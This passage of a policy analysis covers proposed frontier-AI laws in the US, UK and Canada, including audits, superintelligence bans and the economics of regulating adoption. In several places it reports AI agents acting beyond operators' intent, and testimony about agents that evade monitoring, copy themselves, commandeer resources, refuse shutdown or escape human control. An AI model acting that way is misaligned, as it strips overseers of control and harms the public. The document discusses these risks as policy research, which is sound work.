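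| 112 | Large developers hire a licensed independent auditor twice a year | Up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing the audit or withholding records |
| 113 | Employers may not punish staff who report violations of federal AI law | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| 121 | States may not regulate the development of AI models | Laws on how people use AI survive |

The audits are the most demanding part. An auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would check whether the developer follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

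A test that passes a model when its expected benefits exceed its expected losses would be very hard to apply, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the auditor puts the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the same model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The test also lets large benefits to a company's customers offset a risk to people who never use the product.

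If a model fails, the auditor recommends corrections and reports to the US centre. The company must then describe the actions it has taken, "if any". The draft sets fines for refusing an audit but none specifically for rejecting the auditor's advice. A fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year. That could ruin a company with $500 million in revenue, but it would be less than 1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion.

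None of these provisions lets an official block a release. The closest is the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, which the attorney general could ask a court to enforce. The court might then hold a company to a promise not to release a model with certain abilities, but it would struggle to enforce a vague commitment. The commerce secretary could reduce this problem by issuing regulations on how companies set their risk thresholds.

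Sections 102, 111, 112 and 121 would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so those duties might apply for only two years. The restriction on state laws would start immediately, so for several months there could be neither state rules on model development nor the main federal ones.

Congress had not passed the draft by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the draft's supporters will have to start again, this time with Democrats in control of both chambers.

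### Amodei's plan, and a British promise

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would let the government block risky training, a power the draft lacks. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested that labs wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

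The delay is meant for the point at which AI development could become too fast for anyone to supervise. If each model helps build a better one, and does so faster than the model before it, a lab could go through several generations before outsiders finished testing the first. A delay of two or three months would give testers a chance to object, but this would help only if someone had the authority to act on their objections.

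David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that Trump had already resisted calls from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for more oversight. A Democratic Congress could pass a version of the plan next year, but it would need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

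British ministers accepted the principle of such a law earlier but have done less about it. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned legislation, they promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech of May 2026 still contained no bill to impose them. Later that month the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, when the government would replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), Narayan pointed to the rules that already apply to AI "at the point of use" and then to new powers over unregulated chatbots. Neither the rules nor the powers would cover a model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests.

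In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. A month later, ministers still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

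The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since given them a fairly complete list of what a bill could contain. Its November report identified a lack of powers to inspect and stop models, of controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The American draft would make companies explain how they manage the risks of internal use, and would treat the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights as a change that may require a new risk report, but it would restrict neither. The British government is due to respond to the committee's report in January.

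### A moratorium on agents and a ban on superintelligence

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada thought disclosure was far too little. He proposed a moratorium on the latest AI agents, based on a list of abilities he wanted Canada to make illegal, including evading monitoring, rewriting their own code, copying themselves, commandeering resources and refusing to shut down, all without the user's instruction or permission. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the newest agents had gained such abilities in the previous few weeks.

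He proposed an emergency programme alongside the moratorium. The federal government would work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to identify the agents running in Canada. Security agencies would prepare to contain and shut down dangerous ones, and officials would rehearse for attacks on critical infrastructure. Canada would also convene talks on a treaty that the United States and China might sign once they realised they had no alternative. His organisation wanted the prime minister to chair a permanent task force on the subject.

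The monitoring and rehearsals make sense even if Tessari L'Allié is wrong about how close the danger is, because criminals already use agents. The moratorium, which Canada did not adopt, is harder to defend. It would have covered a whole generation of products, including agents that only write office software, because some agents had misbehaved. A narrower rule could require developers to show that an agent shuts down when told to. Tessari L'Allié also told MPs that the government needed to act first on safety and explain later, because there was no time for broad consultation. That is a lot to ask of a legislature, because by the time a ban is in force, the people who would have objected have already lost their products or jobs.

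Conjecture, a British AI safety company, had made a narrower proposal a few months earlier. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and chief technology officer, Gabriel Alfour, appeared on 1 December 2025 before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was running its own AI study. They wanted to ban only superintelligence, by which Leahy meant AI that outperforms every person at every kind of thinking that matters and can escape human control. He said he very much enjoyed many of today's AI products and wanted people to keep using them.

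A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late, because developers often discover a model's abilities well after building it. Leahy and Alfour therefore also wanted to regulate "precursors", the resources and abilities that bring superintelligence closer. Alfour thought precursors with many legitimate uses needed an international agreement. Data centres are economically valuable and hacking skills are militarily valuable, so no country will restrict them on its own. AI that does AI research without human oversight has fewer legitimate uses, which makes it easier to restrict. He also suggested kill switches in every data centre and limits on publishing powerful models' weights.

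A week earlier, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, had told the committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible, so governments should build the technical and legal means to carry one out later. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, raised this alternative with Leahy, who liked it but thought it insufficient because the first superintelligent system might go unrecognised until it was too late to order a shutdown. Leahy also said he had once asked someone at a large technology company whether they could shut down all of its servers, and was told they could not because nobody knew where all of them were. The story is second-hand, but a legislator could ask any cloud provider the same question.

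Leahy's precedent for a worldwide ban was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which rival powers agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It shows that enemies can cooperate against a shared danger, but manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and no government expected the chemicals to bring military dominance. Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, though Leahy admitted that nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build, whereas a finished model is a computer file that is easy to copy.

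### The superintelligence bills

Conjecture's proposal has since become a bill in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that Alfour helped found and Leahy advises, drafted it. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026.

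The bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the draft that ControlAI published, which may differ from the text Sobel introduced, those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Defining the system by its power avoids the question of what counts as smarter than a human. But a prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that an unfinished system was on course to be able to defeat the state.

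Much of the work therefore falls to the rules on precursors. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would create these main offences:

- developing superintelligence, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk;
- deploying or operating it;
- intentionally working to automate AI research to a substantial extent without human approval at each stage;
- failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe against improving certain dangerous skills.

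The skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction. Individuals convicted of any offence but the last could get up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules would also cover AI well short of superintelligence. The draft treats any work designed to make an AI materially better at a listed skill as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm that trained an AI to break into computers unaided, so that its clients could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them, could apparently be committing a crime with a maximum sentence of life. The ban on automated research would also affect current practice, since Alfour told the Canadian committee that companies increasingly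 use AI to develop AI. Supporters may think this is justified, but MPs who back the bill as a ban on a distant rogue AI would also be voting to criminalise work that companies are doing now.

One provision would be useful even without the ban. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of a listed skill, even if the company had broken no law. The order could be renewed only after a review and a statement to Parliament. Bengio and Amodei both want officials to have such a power.

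The bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week after Sobel introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition, but they have endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which could be much milder than his bill.

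In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a similar bill on 23 September, though it is unclear whether they have formally introduced it. According to Cappelletti, the bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

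The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office adds that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty". Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill's wording would also cause problems in court, because "exceeds human cognitive ability" could describe a system that beats people at one task or at all of them.

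### Whether one country can act alone

In a January exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, one peer argued that any regulation of superintelligence will have to be global because AI research can happen almost anywhere. Duvenaud told Canadian MPs that every country has to adapt to AI as fast as possible or lose to those that do, and that no country can do much to slow the process alone.

Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked Alfour, of Conjecture, what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty and kept building AI. Alfour replied that any country that builds superintelligence will lose control of it, so there is nothing to win. He conceded that there is a race before that point, because stronger AI that people can still control brings large advantages.

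His reply can persuade only governments that share his view of the danger. A government that believes it can control superintelligence has strong reason to continue, and one that is unsure may still want to get as close to it as possible before stopping. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so governments racing to get close could easily go too far. A treaty would need inspections strict enough to reassure each side that the other had stopped well short, and the great powers have not begun to negotiate one.

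The objection is weaker against testing and disclosure, and much depends on which country is acting. Duvenaud pointed out that nearly all the important labs are in the United States, which can therefore regulate them by itself. Canada and Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to their hospitals and banks. That would give their officials information and some leverage, though a developer might respond by launching there later. It would not protect Canadians from an accident in a Californian data centre.

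Bengio proposed starting with a few democracies that share the same concerns, since waiting for all 190 or so countries would never work. Duvenaud also favoured such a coalition, and thought it could in principle be large enough that the United States and China would have to include it in negotiations.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and use its standing as host of the first AI safety summit to lead the diplomacy. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but ControlAI's draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so the company could respond to a British ban by moving its most advanced research to California. Britain would then lose both the jobs and the oversight.

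### Ageing thresholds, comfortable incumbents and delayed benefits

A limit based on computing power soon becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth as many calculations to match a model that once took 10²⁶, and the American draft would no longer cover the new model. The draft requires the US centre to recommend new definitions every year, but Congress would have to enact them. The EU, which set its own threshold ten times lower, let the European Commission adjust it without a new law.

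ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by listing dangerous skills, which ministers can add to with Parliament's approval. The drawback is that a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas it knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts. A sensible law would probably use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next.

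Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. The worry is legitimate, and Bengio's remark that companies already do what the European code requires lends it some support, because complying costs the incumbents little. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as the American draft does. But its exemption depends on revenue, so a new lab that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model far above the threshold without any duties. A threshold based on spending would protect small firms without that loophole.

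The charge applies less to Amodei's delay, which would affect labs with a much stronger model than before. Those labs are by definition near the front of the field, and the delay would give their rivals two or three months to catch up. Government power to block training is more worrying in this respect, because an established company with a large legal department and contacts in Washington could survive a dispute that would bankrupt a newcomer. Congress could reduce that danger by setting short deadlines for decisions and allowing quick appeals.

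Laws limiting frontier AI could also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and other benefits. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, raised this concern with Bengio, citing specialised AI that diagnoses disease and helps people with brain injuries. Bengio told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that most AI in medical research is a different kind of system from chatbots and from the superintelligence that companies are pursuing, so society could develop cures without building the dangerous systems. Hospital software like CHARTWatch would fall far below any threshold proposed here.

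His distinction is getting harder to maintain, because the same general models that write software can also help with research. A disclosure law would delay those benefits by the time the paperwork takes. Amodei's wait would restrict a new model's use in building its successor, but a hospital could still buy it. An indefinite ban on automated AI research would sacrifice much more, since it could postpone every later model and any discoveries they might have made. Supporters of a ban accept that loss because they think the alternative may be extinction. How much delay a legislature should tolerate therefore depends mostly on how likely it thinks extinction is.

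## Does regulation slow adoption or make it possible?

For most of the AI that legislators want factories, hospitals and banks to adopt, the debate over whether regulation delays adoption is mainly about money. One side expects rules to drive investment away. Yoshua Bengio told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the trade-off between safety and innovation is "a myth", and that frontier models' unreliability increasingly keeps safety-critical industries from using them. Colin Bennett urged members to be very sceptical when businesses say that prescriptive regulation suppresses investment. He thought safety requirements could lead to better engineering and that there was a real trust gap to close.

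Both sides could be right, because a rule can make AI more expensive to use but also make buyers more willing to use it. Which effect is larger may differ between a hospital and a marketing agency.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

Statistics Canada surveyed 9,494 businesses in mid-2025 for its *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025). Among those with no plans to use AI, only 2.2% said that laws or regulations prevented or restricted it, while 8.1% mentioned privacy or security. Most thought AI was irrelevant to what they sell.

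In Eurostat's 2025 data, 53.6% of firms that had considered AI but weren't using it cited unclear legal consequences as a reason, and 70.3% cited a lack of expertise. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, points out that these firms were only 11.1% of all firms. The gap between the European figures and those from the other survey shrinks when both are converted to shares of all firms.

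| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | Canada, % of all firms | EU, % of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Law (Canada: restrictions; EU: unclear consequences) | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Privacy or data protection | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Lack of skilled staff or expertise | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Not relevant or not useful | 52.1 | 2.0 |

The last row differs so much mainly because Eurostat put the question only to firms that had already considered AI. Eurostat also leaves out financial firms and those with fewer than ten staff.

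Legal worries are about four times as common in the EU, which fits the complaint that European rules discourage companies from adopting AI. But a firm that doesn't know what the law allows may want clearer rules rather than fewer, as financial firms did in Britain, which had no AI statute. Even in the EU, more firms blamed a lack of expertise than legal worries.

Firms also tend to discover obstacles by trying to use AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that medium-sized firms in Denmark, one of Europe's leading adopters, were the most likely in the EU to cite a lack of expertise. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) shows that information and cultural industries are both the heaviest users of AI (42%) and the most likely to report regulatory concerns (22%). A company that names regulation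 as a barrier may therefore already be using AI, perhaps more cautiously than it would like.

In the same survey, finance and insurance, among the most closely supervised industries in Canada, had the second-highest rate of AI use at 40%, compared with 9% in construction. Close supervision evidently doesn't prevent adoption, but these figures are weak evidence that it encourages adoption, because banks work with data far more than builders do. Health care fits Bengio's argument better, since a quarter of its firms reported privacy or cybersecurity concerns and 18% reported regulatory ones.

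Across all industries, the share of Canadian firms using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2% in a year. The new share was well above the 14.5% of firms that had planned to use AI, and the increase was faster than the government's 2034 target requires. Canada had no general AI law that year, but it also had none in the years before, when use grew more slowly.

### What data protection law did to investment

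The best-studied precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for European and American technology firms before and after that date. An early version of their study found that the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American deals. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

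These effects are large enough that legislators should take them seriously, but the investment figure probably overstates Europe's loss. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count fell and the American one rose, so the comparison counted the same deal twice. The figure also covers only the short run, when companies were still working out what the law meant.

The GDPR is only a loose analogy for AI law. It covered almost every business that handled personal data, and its main duties started on a single day. The AI Act's heaviest duties will fall only on high-risk uses, though testing and documentation for those uses could cost more than a typical app developer spent on privacy. Neither study measured whether people became more willing to share data over the following years, the benefit that Bennett's argument about trust would predict.

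Estimates of what the AI Act will cost vary widely. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these would add 5% to 9% to the price. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, warned that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000.

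Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures that a supplier of high-risk AI must have. Researchers working for the Commission estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company that makes medical devices already has one and would mostly need to adapt it. A start-up would have to pay the full cost and recover it from few customers. At the top of the estimate, that adds €165,000 to each sale if the start-up makes two sales, compared with €3,300 if it makes 100.

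Both estimates are forecasts based on a draft that lawmakers later changed. The act also can't explain why Europe was behind before it existed. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* partly blames the act, but it blames shortages of capital and skills more, which have held back European technology for twenty years.

### Distrust has not stopped people using AI

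If distrust kept people from using AI, use should be low in the United States. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly.

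Yet use has grown quickly. The share of Americans who use AI at work every day rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on the job* (2026) reports that the share of Canadian workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 17% to 30% in ten months. Barry Sookman's claim that people adopt AI despite their worries seems right for ordinary office work.

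That claim is less clearly true where a mistake could hurt someone. A patient can't check how software read her scan the way an employee can check a chatbot's draft before sending it. Pollsters asked people about the pace of AI, not whether they would accept a diagnosis from it, so the polls barely test Bengio's argument about safety-critical industries.

Regulation builds trust only if people trust the regulator. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of American voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A new law might reassure people once they have seen it work, but legislators shouldn't expect much extra adoption in its first year.

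### What AI has delivered so far

How much is lost to a delay depends on what AI would have delivered in the meantime. Software is the most favourable case, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when unrecorded AI use was less common.

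With the newest tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases (finished versions that others can use). New apps multiplied in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of them.

They favour the explanation that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human work. In a simplified version of their model, one stage of production depends equally on code, *C*, and human review, *H*, both starting at 1. With that elasticity, output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If review stays the same, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only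 26%.

A law that requires a person to check every AI decision adds work at the stage that is already slowest. Requiring suppliers to test their products thoroughly might instead let customers check less, which would speed up adoption. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers do check less when a product has passed such tests.

Studies of whole firms find smaller gains than studies of single tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of their firms (69%) used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. The productivity figures are executives' judgments rather than measured output, and the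 survey was too early to capture much of what the AI agents of 2026 can do.

Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't is difficult because successful firms tend to adopt new technology first. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) found that AI users were 16.8% more productive than otherwise similar firms. The difference fell to 10.2% after accounting for firms' earlier productivity. It fell to 5.1%, and was no longer statistically significant, after also accounting for their research, cloud computing, robotics and staff training. The data came from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

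*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the same problem with data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. It uses AI adoption by similar American firms to predict how likely each European firm was to adopt AI, so that a European firm's own success would not distort the result. Adoption raised output per worker by 4%, mostly in medium-sized and large firms, without reducing employment. The method works only if whatever led the American firms to adopt AI didn't also raise European productivity in some other way.

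Economists disagree much more about the future of whole economies. In the forecasts that Yotzov and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, while two Goldman Sachs economists expect it to add 1.5 percentage points every year, or about 16% after a decade. The forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. A year's delay in adopting AI would therefore cost the economy a lot under the Goldman forecast and almost nothing under Acemoglu's.

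### Jobs

A firm that produces the same amount with fewer people has raised its productivity, so the gains that ministers promise may include job losses. David Duvenaud told Canada's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI could take over most important white-collar roles within roughly five to ten years, a forecast among the most pessimistic the committee heard. He accepted that AI would create many new jobs, but expected it eventually to do those better than people too. Asked to confirm his dates, he said this was "really hard to predict". He thought the effects would be felt especially over the following two or three years, and that the issue suited a legislature's usual pace better than the security risks did.

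Bengio told the committee that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs because they expect different rates of progress. Those who expect AI's abilities to level off soon predict a small effect, because the effect has been small so far, while those who expect progress to continue at its current rate predict a major one, too fast for societies to adapt to. Bengio doubted that anyone could be sure, but wanted governments to prepare for AI replacing a very large share of jobs within five years. He also warned that profits from automation might go to the countries where companies train the models, leaving countries like Canada with more people to support and less to tax.

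The labour data so far mostly support the first group. Of the Canadian firms that used AI in the year to spring 2025, 89.4% reported no change in staff numbers, 6.3% a decrease and 4.3% an increase. But firms' expectations have worsened. In 2024, 11.1% of firms planning to use AI expected it to increase staff numbers and 9.4% expected it to reduce them. A year later, 7.3% expected increases and 12.2% expected cuts, according to Statistics Canada.

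Averages can also hide losses among particular workers. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. They also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect on pay or employment up to 2024. In their own survey, executives expected to cut staff by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives do the hiring, so their forecast is probably the better guide, although it doesn't cover jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

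American executives' forecasts have also become more pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) initially found little evidence of near-term job losses across the economy. A revised version dated 27 May, covering 734 executives, reported that companies expected small net declines, with larger companies cutting routine clerical jobs most. The public is more pessimistic still. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

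This doesn't refute Duvenaud's forecast, which depends on what future systems will be able to do. But it does suggest that a committee should watch the hiring of young office workers, which would probably fall before the national unemployment rate rose. The AI laws under discussion would help these workers very little, because a bank can comply with every testing duty in the EU's act and still replace its junior analysts.

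### Borrowing for AI

Investors are betting on much larger gains than firms have reported. Some of the money is borrowed, and the Bank of England has warned that debt-financed AI investment poses risks to the financial system. The financing can also be circular, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. This arrangement makes each company's results look better, and trouble at one quickly spreads to the other.

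Regulation could, in principle, make it harder for companies to repay their debts by delaying their revenue. The debts would also be in danger if AI turned out to be less useful than investors hope, or if a serious accident frightened customers away. Financial supervisors can limit banks' lending directly, which makes more sense than weakening safety rules to protect bondholders.

### When a year's delay is worth it

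An example with invented numbers shows how a committee could weigh delay against safety. Suppose a country's electricity companies want to use AI to run their grids. The AI would save them $2 billion a year for ten years, until newer technology replaced it. Each year there would also be a 2% chance of a failure costing $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Without any rule, the AI would therefore be worth a net $1 billion a year, or $10 billion in total.

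Now suppose a safety rule delays the AI by a year but halves the chance of failure to 1%. The companies get only nine years of use, but each year is worth $1.5 billion, for a total of $13.5 billion. The rule leaves the country $3.5 billion better off.

The rule breaks even when the two totals are equal. If *B* is the yearly saving, *p* the yearly chance of failure without the rule, *L* the cost of a failure and *N* the number of years, the rule must lower the yearly chance of failure by at least (*B* − *pL*) / ((*N* − 1)*L*) to make up for the delay. Here that is $1 billion divided by $450 billion, or about 0.22 percentage points, which would lower the chance from 2% to 1.78%.

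The result changes if the AI was safer to begin with. In each row below, the rule still halves the chance of failure.

| Yearly chance of failure without the rule | Ten-year value without the rule | Ten-year value with the rule | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 1% | $15.0 billion | $15.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.5% | $17.5 billion | $16.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
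| 0.2% | $19.0 billion | $17.6 billion | −$1.5 billion |

A rule that halves the risk of failure is worth a year's delay only if the original risk is above about 0.73% a year. Below 0.4%, even a rule that eliminated failures would not be worth the delay.

The result depends most on the estimate of the original chance of failure. Doubling the yearly saving from $2 billion to $4 billion would raise the threshold from 0.73% to about 1.45%, but companies could probably estimate the saving from trials to within a factor of two. They could estimate the cost of a blackout from earlier blackouts. An estimate of the chance of a rare failure in a new system could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. The calculation also applies only to losses that the country can pay for and recover from, not to the catastrophes that Bengio fears.

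The loss from a one-year delay in adopting AI also depends on why the benefits grow over time. If AI improves every year regardless of who uses it, the country loses the first year of savings, which would be the smallest. If companies get better mainly through practice, they all start learning a year late, and the country instead loses the last year of savings, which would be the largest. The Canadian firm data suggest that staff training and other investment matter a lot, so the second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets.

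### What would settle the argument

Starting in 2027, Statistics Canada will publish new business data from a programme called TechStat, covering how common AI is and what benefits and problems come with it. Such surveys would be more useful if statistical agencies everywhere asked the same question, and asked companies that named regulation as a barrier whether they had cancelled a project, delayed it or gone ahead.

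The EU's delayed duties could provide a much stronger test. From December 2027, AI that scores individuals for loans will face the high-risk duties, but AI that scores businesses will not. Researchers could compare adoption of the two within the same banks. If AI for personal loans fell behind and stayed behind, that would be good evidence that the law slows adoption. If it caught up within a year or two, and applicants successfully challenged fewer decisions, the evidence would favor Bennett's argument. Researchers would need to start measuring adoption well before the deadline, because banks may rush to install exempt systems in 2027. The slump that followed would look like an effect of regulation even if banks had only bought early.

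Even a clear finding on how regulation affects adoption would not provide the chance of failure, which decided the electricity example. To estimate that chance, regulators need to know both how many times AI systems fail and how much companies use them. Ten failures in a thousand hours of use call for very different rules than ten in a billion, but regulators can't distinguish the two cases using an incident register that records only failures.

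## Do existing rules cover AI in health care, transport, energy and defence?

Governments wrote safety rules for medicine, roads, power grids and weapons long before modern AI, and people who would leave AI to existing regulators expect those rules to cover it. The rules should work best where products are tested before people rely on them and failures are counted afterwards. British financial supervisors, for instance, mostly notice a bad model afterwards, through its effects on customers. Health care, transport, energy and defence differ widely in how much testing they require and how much people outside the industry learn about failures.

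### Medical software that keeps changing

British ministers have committed the National Health Service (NHS) to becoming the "most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world". They expect care to become safer, faster and more personalised, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*. NHS staff already use AI to spot strokes and skin cancers, and AI voice tools to save time on paperwork, as the government noted in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

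Some of the best evidence that AI benefits health care comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, the software highlighted suspicious areas and sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common.

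In most rich countries, software that helps doctors diagnose disease counts as a medical device. Unless the risk is low, the manufacturer has to show a regulator or an approved body that it works before selling it. These rules suit products that stay the same after approval, such as hip implants, but a company that retrains its AI every few months would have to keep applying for permission or leave hospitals with an outdated model.

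In December 2022 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. For example, a company that sells software for flagging strokes on brain scans might propose to retrain the model every quarter on images from new scanners, test each version on the same 2,000 scans, and release it only if it still catches 95% of strokes. The FDA reviews this plan once, along with the product. The company can then release any version that passes the test without applying again, but it needs a new application if it wants the software to look for tumours as well. Health Canada accepts similar plans.

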